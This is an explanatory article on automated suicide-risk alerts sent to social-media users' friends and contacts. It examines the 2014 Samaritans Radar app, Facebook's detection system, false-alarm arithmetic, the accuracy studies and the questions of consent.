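# Automated suicide-risk alerts to a social-media user's friends and contacts: consent, privacy and harm

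## What an alert to a friend is, and the Samaritans Radar case

A contact alert is a message warning a person that someone they know may be at risk of suicide. It is sent because software found worrying signs in what the user wrote online, such as public posts, searches or private messages. The flagged person is the user whose words set off the alert, and the recipient is the friend, follower, parent or chosen contact who gets it. Some systems alert subscribers, who sign up to hear about other people's posts. Others alert only nominated contacts, whom the user chose in advance and who agreed to the role.

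Such software looks for signs of suicidal ideation, which means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent. It may also look for signs of self-harm, which is deliberate injury to oneself, sometimes without suicidal intent. But the software relies only on wording, and people also use despairing words in jokes, song lyrics and conversations about somebody else's illness. Any such system will therefore send some false alarms, which are alerts about people who are not at risk.

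The argument for alerting a friend is that people sometimes write online what they tell nobody in person, and a friend who would have answered may never see it. But the flagged person may not have wanted that friend to know, and may not have known that software was scanning their posts. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans tried the idea on more than a million Twitter accounts. The trial lasted nine days, and most of the arguments about contact alerts came up during that time.

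### The steps of an alert

An alert passes through as many as five steps. Software first collects text from a platform's public feed or from inside an app or device. It then compares the text with a list of phrases, or runs it through a statistical model trained on earlier examples, and flags possible signs of risk. In some designs, a person reviews the flagged text. The system then notifies a recipient, who may phone, send a cautious message, decide the post was a joke, or leave the alert unread.

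Detecting someone at risk is not enough without an intervention to follow (*Multi-task learning to detect suicide ideation and mental disorders among social media users*, 2023), and with a contact alert the intervention is whatever an untrained acquaintance happens to do. The operator can advise the recipient but cannot ensure that they are tactful, awake when the alert arrives, or actually a friend.

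Designs differ mainly in who monitors, who has agreed, who is told and what they are told. A platform can scan its own users, a charity can connect to the platform from outside, or a parent can install software on a child's phone. This choice determines which text can be scanned and who keeps a record of it. Agreement may come from the person whose posts are scanned, from the recipient, from both, or from a parent alone. The recipient may be one nominated contact or anybody who follows the account, so the same five steps may alert a sister whom a woman has nominated or send her posts to a former partner. The message can contain the post itself or only a suggestion to get in touch. Seeing the post lets the recipient judge whether it was a joke, while a suggestion alone reveals less about the flagged person's private life but leaves the recipient to guess what is wrong.

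Contact alerts are often confused with two other responses to the same warning signs. A system can show the user a helpline number, which the user is free to ignore and nobody else learns about. Or the operator can ask the police or another emergency service for a wellness check, a visit to see whether the person is safe, which can happen even if the person doesn't want it. A contact alert lies between the two because it informs another person, but one with no official powers.

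In 2014, Twitter already had a version of the helpline response, which it used only when one user reported another's account. Its safety staff checked the report and, if they thought it accurate, sent both users recommendations and contact details for Samaritans, the charity that soon tried a different approach with Radar.

### How Radar worked

Samaritans, founded by Chad Varah in 1953, offers emotional support to people in distress through about 200 branches and 20,000 volunteers in the UK and Ireland. Two of its main principles are confidentiality and the caller's right to self-determination (Basu and Jones, 2015, *Samaritans Radar*). It usually waits for the person in distress to phone, write or visit, so it could not help people who posted about suicide on Twitter but did not contact it. The charity had come across cases in which people posted about suicide there, got no reply and went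 on to die by suicide, according to Responsible Data's case study *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*.

On 29 October 2014 the charity launched Samaritans Radar, a free web application built by the digital agency Jam. Its stated aim was to give people a "second chance" to see a worrying tweet from a friend. Twitter users worldwide were sending about 500 million tweets a day, and friends could miss one posted at a quiet hour. The charity intended Radar mainly for young adults aged 18 to 35. On launch day the marketing magazine The Drum (2014) reported that the charity hoped to extend Radar to other platforms and to other problems, such as bullying and eating disorders.

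The launch release relied on research from Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah. Jashinsky and colleagues (2013), in *Tracking Suicide Risk Factors Through Twitter in the US*, filtered three months of tweets using keywords and phrases drawn from known risk factors for suicide. They marked 37,717 of 1,659,274 tweets as at-risk. They grouped these by state, compared the result with each state's official age-adjusted suicide rate, and found a strong correlation. Midwestern and western states had more suicide-related tweeters than expected, and southern and eastern states had fewer.

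This finding suggests that more people die by suicide in states where more people tweet about suicidal feelings, which could help a health department decide where to spend money. It does not show that the people who sent those 37,717 tweets were themselves in danger, much less that an email to their followers would have helped them. The abstract's conclusion that individuals at risk "may be detected through social media" goes further than a comparison of state totals can support. The researchers' idea for an app was also quite unlike Radar. As BYU's *Suicidal talk on Twitter mirrors suicide rates* describes it, a school would first get students' permission to receive what they post, and the software would then notify a counsellor, whose job it would be to respond.

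Radar's phrases came partly from Cardiff University, where Jonathan Scourfield's group had analysed the language of websites that people visit to express suicidal thoughts. In an article that PsyPost republished as *How suicide prevention app alerts you to signs of distress on Twitter* (2014), Scourfield explained that some phrases stated a threat to life and others only suggested hopelessness or worthlessness. Initial testing with 300 young people led the developers to refine the wording and remove some of the false alarms. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* listed phrases including "hate myself", "tired of being alone", "depressed" and "need someone to talk to", any of which a person can write on an ordinary bad day.

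A subscriber signed up on a website and gave Radar access to their Twitter account. From then on, the software scanned the public tweets of everyone the subscriber followed, anywhere in the world. Nobody asked those people for permission or told them about the scanning, and the website assured subscribers that nobody would. When it flagged a tweet, Radar emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet.

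The blogger celesteh (2014) signed up for Radar to see what would arrive. The first email concerned a sarcastic remark about mental health funding, aimed at Samaritans itself. The second arrived about 20 minutes after a tweet announcing an immediate intention to die. A later alert took seven minutes. Gmail sorted the emails into a secondary tab, so the blogger's phone gave no notification. The email said that someone the subscriber followed "may be going through a tough time" and linked to a page showing the tweet and the question "Are you worried about this Tweet?", with buttons for yes and no. Clicking yes brought up tips, which included checking whether the tweet was out of character by reading the person's other tweets, asking gently how they were doing, approaching them together with a mutual friend, suggesting a meeting or phone call, and passing on the charity's number. This was sensible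 advice for a friend, but subscribers were never asked whether they were friends with the person. celesteh wondered about a manager getting such an email about someone who worked under them.

Radar sent alerts without anyone reviewing them first. Subscribers judged whether the software was right only after learning of the tweet, and each yes or no was used to improve the app, according to *Samaritans Radar*, an entry on the website of D&AD, a design and advertising awards body that gave the campaign one of its Pencil awards. Software was assessing the state of mind of people who had never heard of Radar, and an acquaintance then marked that assessment right or wrong.

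The system also kept records. In *Samaritans Radar*, the data-protection specialist Jon Baines (2014) quoted the charity's launch-day notes for journalists, which listed what it would store: the identity of each subscriber and of everyone they followed, the flagged tweets for 30 days, and a running count of flags against each individual. Within two days the charity had cut the 30 days to seven and removed the line about the count. Joe Ferns, its executive director of policy, research and development, said the line was left over from an earlier stage of development.

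By 2 November, about 3,000 people had activated Radar and it was tracking some 1.64 million accounts, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). That is nearly 550 monitored accounts for each subscriber, and only the subscribers had agreed to take part.

### The defence

Samaritans maintained throughout that Radar revealed nothing, because it read only public tweets, excluded private accounts, and alerted only subscribers who could already see the tweet. The charity told The Register that its staff neither received the alerts nor viewed the tweets (*Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you*, 2014). Ferns compared Radar to an automated version of Twitter's own search. celesteh, who had used Radar, largely agreed and found it much less invasive than Facebook.

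Samaritans believes that ordinary people can make a big difference by listening to one another, and it created Radar to prompt more of them to do so. Ferns said in the launch release that failing to engage with people who express distress online risked "driving them underground". Subscribers had no obligation to act on an alert, but the charity thought it reasonable to assume that people who signed up wanted to help their friends. It also said that Radar had been in development for over a year, with help from academics and tests on several groups of users. TheJournal.ie's *Is the new Samaritans app an invasion of privacy* reported that those groups included young people with mental health problems.

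The charity was slow to let individuals opt out of Radar. When a Twitter user asked how to do so, Ferns suggested making their tweets private, which meant giving up a public account to avoid a service they had never joined. Radar had an opt-out list, or "whitelist", but the charity had made it for organisations that routinely use the trigger phrases in their work. On 30 October the charity opened the list to individuals, who had to send it a direct message on Twitter to be added.

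O'Halloran (2014), in *Samaritans*, a blog post that answered the charity's statement line by line, objected to this arrangement because Twitter let people send direct messages only to accounts that followed them. The charity said it had switched off that restriction, and O'Halloran replied that no such switch existed. The larger problem was that an opt-out list protects only people who know about it. Everyone else among the 1.64 million remained included, and those who did opt out had to give their names to the organisation they wanted to avoid.

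By 4 November Samaritans had turned to a legal defence. After taking further advice, Ferns said that the charity was neither the controller nor the processor of the data, the two roles that carry duties under data protection law, and that an exemption for "vital interests" would probably apply if it were either. EDRi, a European digital rights group, replied in *Samaritans RADAR monitors tweets* (2014) that the software's guess about a person's mental state was arguably new personal data, that its accuracy was doubtful, and that nobody had agreed to its being produced or passed on.

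### Objections and support

Press coverage of the launch was mostly favourable, but the reaction on Twitter was not. According to TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users*, that reaction began among people with experience of mental health problems, people who work in mental health, and their friends and relatives. They then brought in lawyers and technologists.

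Their most basic complaint was that Radar treated a user's Twitter followers as friends. The charity said it had designed the app for people who use Twitter to keep in touch with friends. But anyone can follow a public account without permission, so a user may have followers they have never met or would rather avoid. A former Samaritans volunteer asked readers to imagine that their "3am mental health crisis tweet" was going to people who wished them ill. Stalkers and bullies could subscribe to Radar like anyone else. The charity also seems to have confused who was following whom in its statement suspending the app. It promised to make Radar safe for "both subscribers and their followers", but Radar scanned the tweets of people whom subscribers followed.

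Another complaint was that Radar's makers took despairing tweets as cries for help. Many of the people who objected used Twitter to share their feelings with others who would understand, and they did not want an intervention each time. Responsible Data adds that someone with few followers who posts a public tweet while most of them are asleep can reasonably expect almost nobody to read it. An email alert the same night makes it more likely that someone will. Some people said they would censor themselves or leave Twitter, and so lose the company that had been helping them.

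The technology writer Adrian Short gathered these objections into a petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), which asked Twitter to cut off the charity's access to its data and drew 1,253 supporters. Short praised the charity's telephone work and warned that people who felt watched by Samaritans on Twitter might stop phoning the charity in a crisis.

A later survey, from March and April 2015, bears on that warning. It covered 317 users of the charity's email service, two-thirds of whom had been feeling suicidal when they last made contact. Only 2 to 3% actively distrusted Samaritans on confidentiality, anonymity or self-determination. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers recruited through the charity's own emails, so they would have missed anyone whom Radar had put off writing to Samaritans.

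*Twitter, Apps, and Depression* (2014), a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, did not find the privacy objection especially convincing, since a concerned friend could watch someone's tweets unaided and nobody would mind. Its worry was that Radar could make depressed people doubt their friends' kindness. Depression inclines people to explain away signs that others care about them. If Radar became common, a depressed person might attribute any friendly enquiry to an automatic email, even if the friend had never used the app and had simply noticed. The post acknowledged that this was speculation. A reader replied that people give similar reasons for not confronting a suicidal friend, and that holding back does more harm. They could both be right, since the reader was considering one conversation in a crisis, while the post was considering how people might interpret friendly enquiries in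 a society where Radar was common.

Radar had defenders, particularly in the charity sector. Kirsty Weakley, a journalist in the sector's trade press, thought the criticism alarmist and feared it would scare other charities away from new technology. She regularly checked some people's Twitter profiles to make sure they were all right, and in *Charities must not let the backlash against the Samaritans Radar app*, Weakley (2014) welcomed a tool that would do it for her. She would have felt terribly guilty if she missed a friend's tweet about self-harm, and if someone phoned because one of her own tweets had worried them, she would be pleased that they cared. She explains well what a good recipient would want, but has less to say about people with a hostile follower or a history of unwelcome interventions, who were the ones objecting. Her only answer to the fear of self-censorship was Ferns's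 statement that vulnerable people go online hoping someone will reach out. Some surely do, but they might behave differently once they knew about Radar.

Scourfield, whose research had supplied some of the phrases, called the app "a positive step forward but not a panacea" and acknowledged that there was not yet strong evidence for any method of preventing suicide online. Some critics also would rather have fixed Radar than ended it. One Twitter user quoted in Scourfield's article hoped that its core would survive, provided that everyone involved consented. O'Halloran suggested that the app could tell you when a particular friend wanted to connect with you on Radar, and you could accept or politely decline. This would have addressed most of the critics' objections, but the app would have scanned far fewer people and probably missed some who needed help but would never have accepted.

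The overall balance of opinion on Radar is unclear. Digiday (2014) reported that most of the tweets about it were negative, and by an early count only 4% of the tweets it flagged were genuine. But people who resented being scanned had much more reason to say so in public than people who didn't mind, so we can't tell from the hashtag what most Twitter users with mental health problems thought.

### Suspension, apology and consultation

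Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November 2014. In the announcement, Ferns cited the serious concerns of people with mental health conditions, apologised to anyone the affair had distressed, and said the charity would test changes to the app, so it still planned to bring Radar back. On 14 November the charity apologised again, said it had learned that it "must consult even more widely", and promised to delete the data, as Civil Society's *Data from controversial Samaritans app to be deleted* (2014) reported.

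Samaritans closed Radar permanently on 10 March 2015. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) quotes its chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, as saying that the app was "not the right online tool". *ICO* (2015), on Baines's blog Information Rights and Wrongs, reports that the UK's data protection regulator also concluded that the charity had failed to comply with the law. Samaritans says it has deleted everything associated with the app. Critics had asked for this, but it also removed records that might have shown whether any alert had led to a useful conversation.

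More than a year of development and testing failed to predict these problems. Digiday's sources in advertising blamed the way Radar was launched. They said Samaritans and its agency relied on focus groups and then released it to everybody at once with a publicity campaign, instead of first trying it on a small group and listening to the response. Responsible Data thinks the developers mostly imagined the good uses. The trial with 300 young people tested wording. It could show that a phrase was catching too many jokes, but not how people felt about strangers receiving emails about them, unless somebody asked.

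Afterwards, for six months in 2015, the charity ran a consultation called Digital Futures, which heard from people who had looked for support online, for themselves or for others, and from professionals and the charity's own volunteers. It also held a discussion day with experts on privacy and technology, and published the findings that November. Between 2015 and 2017, Julie Brownlie and Frances Shaw of Edinburgh University did the research that included the email survey. They warned the charity of particular risks in anything people could see as "emotional surveillance", including the use of algorithms to find distress on social media. They also described a conflict over what makes an online space safe. Some people need to be able to say they feel suicidal without anyone intervening, but those who read their posts may feel a responsibility to respond.

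## How posts are flagged and how often the flag is wrong

Radar used keyword matching to find worrying tweets, flagging any that contained a phrase on a list. This method is fast and cheap to run, and anybody can see afterwards why a post was flagged. But it flags a phrase whether or not the writer means it.

Twitter users spent much of Radar's nine days pointing out that it could mistake jokes for signs of suicide risk. Digiday quoted one who tweeted about making a mixtape of smooth jazz and perhaps ending it all with a bit of Alfonzo Blackwell. A reporter for The Register deliberately set off an alert with a joke. Scourfield, writing in the PsyPost article, expected trouble with flippant remarks such as feeling suicidal because of a boring maths lesson. The charity conceded that the app was "not good at sarcasm and jokes yet", according to How We Get To Next's *Why an App Monitoring Your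 Distress on Twitter Does More Harm*.

Slang causes the same problem, since a teenager who writes "I'm dead" under a video has usually just laughed at it. Quotations are even harder to interpret. Engadget pointed out that sad lyrics and film quotes could trigger Radar, but a person may post the same lyric because they like the song or because it expresses something they can't say themselves. Radar also took some of its phrases from websites where people are much more likely to mean a despairing phrase than they are on Twitter, which made its flags less reliable.

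A longer keyword list catches more people at risk but also flags more jokes. Any list misses people who avoid the obvious words, as many people at risk do. False alarms also make the true alerts less useful, because a subscriber who keeps getting emails about song lyrics may stop opening them.

### Facebook's detection system, 2017–2018

Facebook also had trouble telling exaggerated complaints about homework from real suicide risk. For years it had relied on friends and relatives to report worrying posts, but many posts went unreported or were reported too late. In 2017 it began to look for them with machine learning, and in 2018 it published two accounts that explain step by step how it moved beyond a phrase list. The system showed flagged users helpline numbers and suggested that they get in touch with a friend, but it did not alert their contacts. In serious cases the company could call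 the local authorities.

Facebook's engineers started with a list of phrases from experts (Facebook, 2018). They gave up on simple rules because of posts like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". Instead, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts new posts by their similarity to examples that people have already labelled.

Facebook trained its classifier on posts that showed a suicide risk and posts that did not. The positive examples were posts that friends had reported and Facebook's trained reviewers had judged to show a risk. The negative examples were at first all other text posts on Facebook. Almost none of those mentioned death, so the classifier kept flagging harmless posts. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, by the company's product director Card (2018), the "big breakthrough" was to use a much smaller set of negative examples, the posts that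 friends had reported but reviewers had rejected. Many of these were jokes about homework. Their wording resembled that of the positive examples but their meaning differed, so the classifier had to learn that difference.

The first version cut each post into chunks of varying length, known as n-grams, and counted how often each chunk appeared in the positive and the negative examples. It gave a high weight to chunks that were much more common in the positive examples and a negative weight to those much more common in the negative ones. The program then used these weights to score each new post.

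A second classifier did the same for the comments on the post. If friends were asking "Are you OK?", they were probably taking the post seriously. The engineers then put both scores, the time of day, the day of the week and the type of post into a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees. Experts had told them that suicidal thoughts were common in the early hours of the morning and on Sundays. Any post that scored above a threshold went to a human reviewer.

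Later the engineers added neural networks that represent words by their meanings, so the system could recognise relevant phrases that had never appeared in its training examples. They trained one of these networks on comments alone, using posts that reviewers had escalated as possible emergencies. Friends of people in imminent danger tended to write "Tell me where you are", while friends of people in less urgent trouble wrote "Call anytime". In the best version, text accounted for 80% of the inputs' importance to the prediction, and circumstances such as the number of reactions accounted for the rest. Facebook ran several classifiers together to maximise recall, the share of genuine cases that a system catches.

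The software also ranked the posts that users had reported, so that reviewers saw the most urgent first. Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, describe this "queue prioritization" and add that Facebook has not published the criteria its reviewers use. This also makes the classifier's accuracy hard to judge, because it was trained on the reviewers' decisions. It learned to predict what a Facebook reviewer would decide about a post, and nobody outside the company knows how often the reviewers judged the person's risk correctly.

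Facebook called friends' comments and reports its strongest signal, so its system works best when friends have already noticed a post. This also limits what contact alerts could gain from such a system. Samaritans built Radar for tweets that nobody had answered, where a classifier like Facebook's would have lacked its strongest signal.

Facebook published little about how well the system worked. Its engineers wrote that the classifier was "not 100 percent effective" at finding every genuine post, but gave no figures for missed posts or false alarms. Card reported over 1,000 wellness checks in the first year or so, but did not say how many found someone in danger, or how many posts the software had flagged to produce them. Both accounts now carry a notice from 2021 that they may be out of date. Meta's current page, *Suicide prevention*, still describes pattern recognition, ranking and human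 review, but gives no accuracy figures. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a 2022 review of research on the platform, also noted a lack of quantitative studies evaluating prevention there.

### Why most alerts can be false even when the software is good

An accuracy figure would need careful interpretation anyway, because a system can classify almost everybody correctly and still send mostly false alarms. For example, suppose a platform has 1,000,000 users and 1 in 1,000 of them is at risk. Its software flags 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else.

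Of the 1,000 people at risk, the software flags 900 and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. The platform therefore sends 10,890 alerts, of which 900 concern someone at risk. The positive predictive value is 8.3%, so about eleven alerts in twelve are false alarms. This happens because the base rate, the share of people at risk, is only 1 in 1,000, so wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else produces more alerts than correctly flagging 90% of the people at risk.

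Catching all 1,000 people at risk would raise the positive predictive value only to 9.1%. Reducing the share of people not at risk who are wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The last row of the table uses error rates closer to those researchers have found in practice.

| At-risk users flagged | Other users wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true alert |
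|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 11.1 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 45% | 5% | 450 | 49,950 | 0.9% | 111 |

Those last rates come from *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The studies mostly used health records, insurance claims and national registries rather than social media, but they tested predictions against later suicides or hospital treatment for self-harm. In the studies that followed a group of patients and predicted suicide, the algorithms identified 45% of those who died by suicide and wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest.

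The example's 1% error rate is per user, but a system like Radar checks posts, and each post is another chance of a mistake, so the error rate per post must be much lower. If someone writes 1,000 posts a year and the mistakes are independent of one another, the software can wrongly flag only about 1 harmless post in 100,000 to keep that person's yearly chance of a false alarm at 1%.

### When the benefits outweigh the false alarms

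A low positive predictive value doesn't settle whether to send alerts, since one true alert may do much more good than a false alarm does harm. Let B be the average benefit of a true alert and H the average harm of a false one. In the first row of the table, the alerts do more good than harm overall if

900 × B > 9,990 × H,

which means that B must be more than 11.1 times H. In general, the benefit of a true alert must exceed the harm of a false alarm by at least the ratio of false alarms to true alerts. With the better software in the second row, B has to be only slightly larger than H. With the error rates in the third, it has to be 111 times as large.

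A supporter of alerts could reasonably think that the benefit of one true alert easily outweighs the harm of 11.1 false alarms. Suppose that 1 true alert in 100 prevents a death. The 900 true alerts then save nine lives, with 1,110 false alarms for each life saved. If a false alarm is a slightly awkward phone call from a friend, most people would accept 1,110 of them to save a life. They might not accept 1,110 police visits, or 1,110 emails telling an abusive former partner that the user may be at risk of suicide. So the case for alerts depends heavily on who receives them and what the recipient does next, perhaps more than on the software.

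The assumption that 1 alert in 100 prevents a death is invented, and Radar left no data to replace it. B is an average over all true alerts, including those that the recipient ignores or handles badly. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a law article, lists unnecessary confinement, violent encounters with police and increased suicide risk among the possible harms of AI prediction. Some of these could happen to people who really are at risk, which would reduce B. If B were negative, software that correctly flagged more people would do more harm.

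The rule also leaves out two harms. People the software never flags may still write less freely because it is there, and recipients who get too many false alarms stop responding to true ones. The ratio is therefore a minimum for B.

Spittal and colleagues checked the algorithms in their review against twelve accepted principles for medical screening, one of which is that the overall benefits outweigh the harms. The algorithms fully met one principle and partly met another, but did not meet the one about benefits. The researchers concluded that such algorithms are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. But they had in mind expensive treatments such as a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and a text message from a friend costs much less. One study they cite found that the top 5% of patients by predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. Patients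 in that group were nearly ten times as likely to die by suicide as the average patient in the study, which could justify an inexpensive, gentle intervention even if almost all of them would have survived without it.

### At risk of what?

"At risk" could mean anything from a miserable week to death within the year, and the share of flags that are right depends heavily on which outcome is meant. Spittal and colleagues calculated this share, called the positive predictive value, for a hypothetical algorithm that flags people who will go on to have the outcome at ten times the rate at which it flags everyone else, which is slightly better than the pooled results. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide in a year, and 0.1% of flags for suicide would be right. About 1.5% harm themselves in a year, and 13.2% of flags for self-harm would be right. Among people whom a hospital has recently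 treated for self-harm, about 16% harm themselves again within a year, and 66% of flags would be right.

A designer can therefore make an alert look more accurate by choosing a more common target. Distress is the most common, and Radar's emails said only that someone "may be going through a tough time", which was probably true of many people who tweeted that they were depressed. But a true alert about a bad day is worth much less than one about a person close to suicide, so B falls as the positive predictive value rises. Taking the accuracy from one target and the benefit from another would be a mistake. Samaritans came close to making it with Radar. Its publicity relied on research about suicide, but according to a letter from the UK's data protection regulator on Information Rights and Wrongs, the charity told the regulator at a meeting that people sought its help for many reasons and that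 the service was not aimed at those with possible mental health problems.

SAIPH is a model that scores Twitter users for their risk of developing suicidal ideation. *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* acknowledges that the main outcome was whether people expressed such ideation on social media. People who think about suicide but never post about it therefore count as negatives, although their friends are the least likely to know about those thoughts.

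### What tests on social media have found

The most recent survey of this research is *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* by García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026). They last searched the literature in September 2026 and included 18 studies. They considered only models that use psychological information, such as signs of hopelessness or loneliness, and left out conference papers and models built on word statistics alone, so their results don't cover the whole field.

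Some models scored very high, with one reaching an AUC of 0.995. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But García-Martínez and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high in 13 of the 18 studies and unclear in the other five. Common problems were small or unbalanced samples, no test on independent data, and possible leakage of information from the test data into the training.

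The highest scores tend to come from collections of posts that researchers assembled. The model with the AUC of 0.995 sorted 57,306 texts, about half of them suicidal, a far higher share than in an ordinary feed. Scores are lower in studies that recruited people, asked them about suicidal thoughts and then examined their accounts. In a study of 142 Instagram users in Hawaii, 23% reported current suicidal ideation. The best model found 52% of them and wrongly flagged 8% of the others, so 65% of the users it flagged had suicidal thoughts. If the error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 25% on a platform where 1 user in 20 had such thoughts, and to 0.65% where 1 in 1,000 did.

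One of the 18 studies may not belong in the list. García-Martínez and colleagues record 69% accuracy for a model of acute suicidality among 52 young Instagram users. But *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?*, which appears to be the paper they cite, attributes its 69% to the language participants used in interviews and reports that their Instagram captions did not predict acute suicidality.

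SAIPH has the best evidence of the group, since its developers tested it on two new sets of survey respondents, 159 students and 307 adults. It separated those with stronger suicidal ideation from the rest with an AUC of 0.80, and its scores followed short-term changes in ideation, though weakly (a correlation of 0.27). This suggests that posts contain some information about their writers' thoughts beyond what they state outright. It is much less clear that this is enough to justify emailing someone else. Where gender is known, the participants in these studies are mostly women, and many are young. Men die by suicide considerably more often, so a model could do well on such samples and still miss many of the people most likely to die.

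Newer language models are much better than a phrase list at recognising a joke, which should reduce one kind of false alarm, but this doesn't show that they can predict what a person will do. The studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled include two relevant tests, both on hospital data. TransformEHR, which uses the same kind of neural network as modern language models, was used to predict suicide within 180 days among 126,800 US veterans who had been psychiatric inpatients. It identified 45% of those who died by suicide and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others. Because so few of the veterans died this way, only 1.6% of its flags were correct, or about 60 false alarms for each correct one. Guardian-BERT, a language model applied to records that included doctors' free-text notes, identified self-harm, and 87% of its flags were correct. But self-harm was much more common in that sample, at 18%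 of 778 patients, and the study compared known cases with other patients, a design that tends to exaggerate accuracy. Even a model that recognised every joke would still have to predict a rare event, which is why most of TransformEHR's flags were wrong.

### The 4% figure for Radar

The only published figure for Radar's own accuracy comes from Digiday, which wrote in November 2014 that, according to The Register, a "mere 4 percent" of flagged tweets had been "validated as genuine". Digiday didn't say who had validated the tweets, how, or how many they had checked. The Register's 2 November article on Radar doesn't include this figure, so Digiday either took it from another article or made a mistake.

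By 19 December the regulator had written to Samaritans that "figures in the media suggest" only 4% of email alerts were genuine, and had questioned whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair. The regulator was only repeating press reports, though its letter makes the figure look official. The figure had also originally referred to tweets, not emails, and one tweet could produce emails to several subscribers.

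The 4% may have come from the yes and no buttons that Radar showed subscribers beside each flagged tweet, since the charity or its agency could easily have counted the yeses. If so, the figure measures how often subscribers were worried rather than how often people were at risk. Many early subscribers were probably critics or journalists trying to trick the app, which would have lowered the figure. No one has confirmed this explanation, and Samaritans has deleted the data needed to check it.

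If the 4% figure is right, there were 24 false alarms for every true alert. That is plausible for software that searched for the word "depressed", but the press gave no source for the figure, so it is weak evidence either way. The charity's own testing is also weak evidence. According to the regulator, most of the people who tested Radar before launch had some connection to the project, and many were keen for it to succeed.

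### What a human reviewer can correct

Facebook had a trained person review flags before any response, while Radar left that job to the subscriber. Reviewers can be very effective at catching keyword-matching errors. Suppose, again for illustration, that reviewers look at all 10,890 flags in the first example, let through 95% of the true ones and reject 90% of the false ones. That leaves 855 true alerts and 999 false alarms. The positive predictive value rises from 8.3% to 46%, and B has to be only 1.2 times H. However, 45 people at risk lose their alert, the remaining alerts arrive later, and someone has to pay the reviewers.

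Human review also lets the software flag more posts. Facebook could aim for high recall because a false flag took up some of a reviewer's time, whereas each time Radar wrongly flagged a post, it emailed one of the user's followers about them.

A reviewer cannot help the 100 people whom the software never flagged. A reviewer also cannot tell from a sincere post what its writer will do next, and the prediction models fail for the same reason. Halsband and Heinrichs mention a 2018 case in which Facebook alerted emergency services about a woman, and a police officer made her have a mental health check although she repeatedly said that she did not intend to harm herself. She may have been telling the truth or hiding her intentions, and a reviewer who saw only her posts could not have known which.

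A friend may know things about the user that a professional reviewer doesn't. Someone who knows that a woman quotes the same miserable song every Friday can dismiss an alert that would puzzle a reviewer, and can also be alarmed by a cheerful message that a reviewer would pass. The friend who would receive the alert is therefore often the best judge of a doubtful post. But the review is meant to spare that friend a needless alert, and asking them about the post would reveal the concern.

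## Consent: who must agree, and whether posting in public counts

In 2014, Samaritans justified its Radar app's scanning of people's tweets without their consent by saying that the tweets were public. Samaritans now lists the lack of consent on its website among the concerns that led it to suspend the app. Anyone who wants to scan public posts can make the same argument, so it matters whether the argument is right.

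### What makes consent valid

Consent is permission for something a person could otherwise object to. In medicine and research, it normally counts only if it is informed, voluntary, specific and revocable, and the person has the capacity to give it.

For a contact alert, consent is informed if the user knows that software scans their posts, who may hear about them, and how often the software is wrong. It is voluntary if they can refuse without losing something they need, such as the account itself. It is specific if it covers this particular use. A woman who lets a platform use her posts to choose adverts has not agreed to let it email her brother about her suicide risk. Consent is revocable if the user can withdraw it later. The user must also have capacity, which means being able to understand the decision and weigh it up at the time.

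Pendse, Stapleton and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data*, propose a similar list for all digital mental health data and add that asking for consent must not be a burden. Someone in distress may give up on a service that keeps interrupting them with forms, and the paper calls for research on how much asking puts people off.

Most users have the capacity to decide who should be alerted about them when scanning starts, long before any crisis. A system can ask them then and rely on the answer later, when severe distress may have impaired their judgement. This is the idea behind nominated contacts.

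The user also has two things to agree to: having their posts scanned and having their contacts alerted. Someone might be glad if software detected signs of a bad week in their posts and showed them a helpline number, but still not want it to message their mother.

### Whose consent an alert needs

The person whose posts the software scans has the most at stake, but the recipient also takes on worry and perhaps a sense of responsibility. Radar's subscribers agreed to this only in general terms. One of them might have signed up with a sister in mind and then received an email about a colleague they barely knew. Not every follower wants that responsibility. In a focus group for *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, one man said he unfollows people who post vaguely that their life is terrible.

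McKernan, Clayton and Walsh (2018), in *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, recommend that hospitals using software to predict suicide risk get consent from clinicians as well as patients. The case for asking friends before sending them alerts is at least as strong, because friends have less training than clinicians and no off-duty hours. To give informed consent, recipients need to know that many alerts are false alarms, that the absence of an alert doesn't mean the user is safe, and what to do when an alert arrives.

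Many systems also scan the words of people who are neither the user nor the recipient. Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"*, showed 33 online safety experts a dashboard where teenagers can upload their private messages for software to check for sexual solicitation and bullying. Some experts objected that the messages were other people's data too. The dashboard also estimates whether each correspondent is a stranger, friend, partner or relative, and those correspondents may never have heard of it.

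A user's posts may also reveal the health of a spouse or child who isn't on the platform, as Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021) point out in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*. If a woman posts that her husband has stopped taking his medication, anyone who receives an alert containing the post learns about him as well.

Getting permission from all these people would be impossible in practice. A system that scanned only what the user wrote would lose friends' comments, which Facebook found to be among its most useful signals, and the husband would be no better off. It is more realistic to require that the alert reveal as little as possible about anyone except the user.

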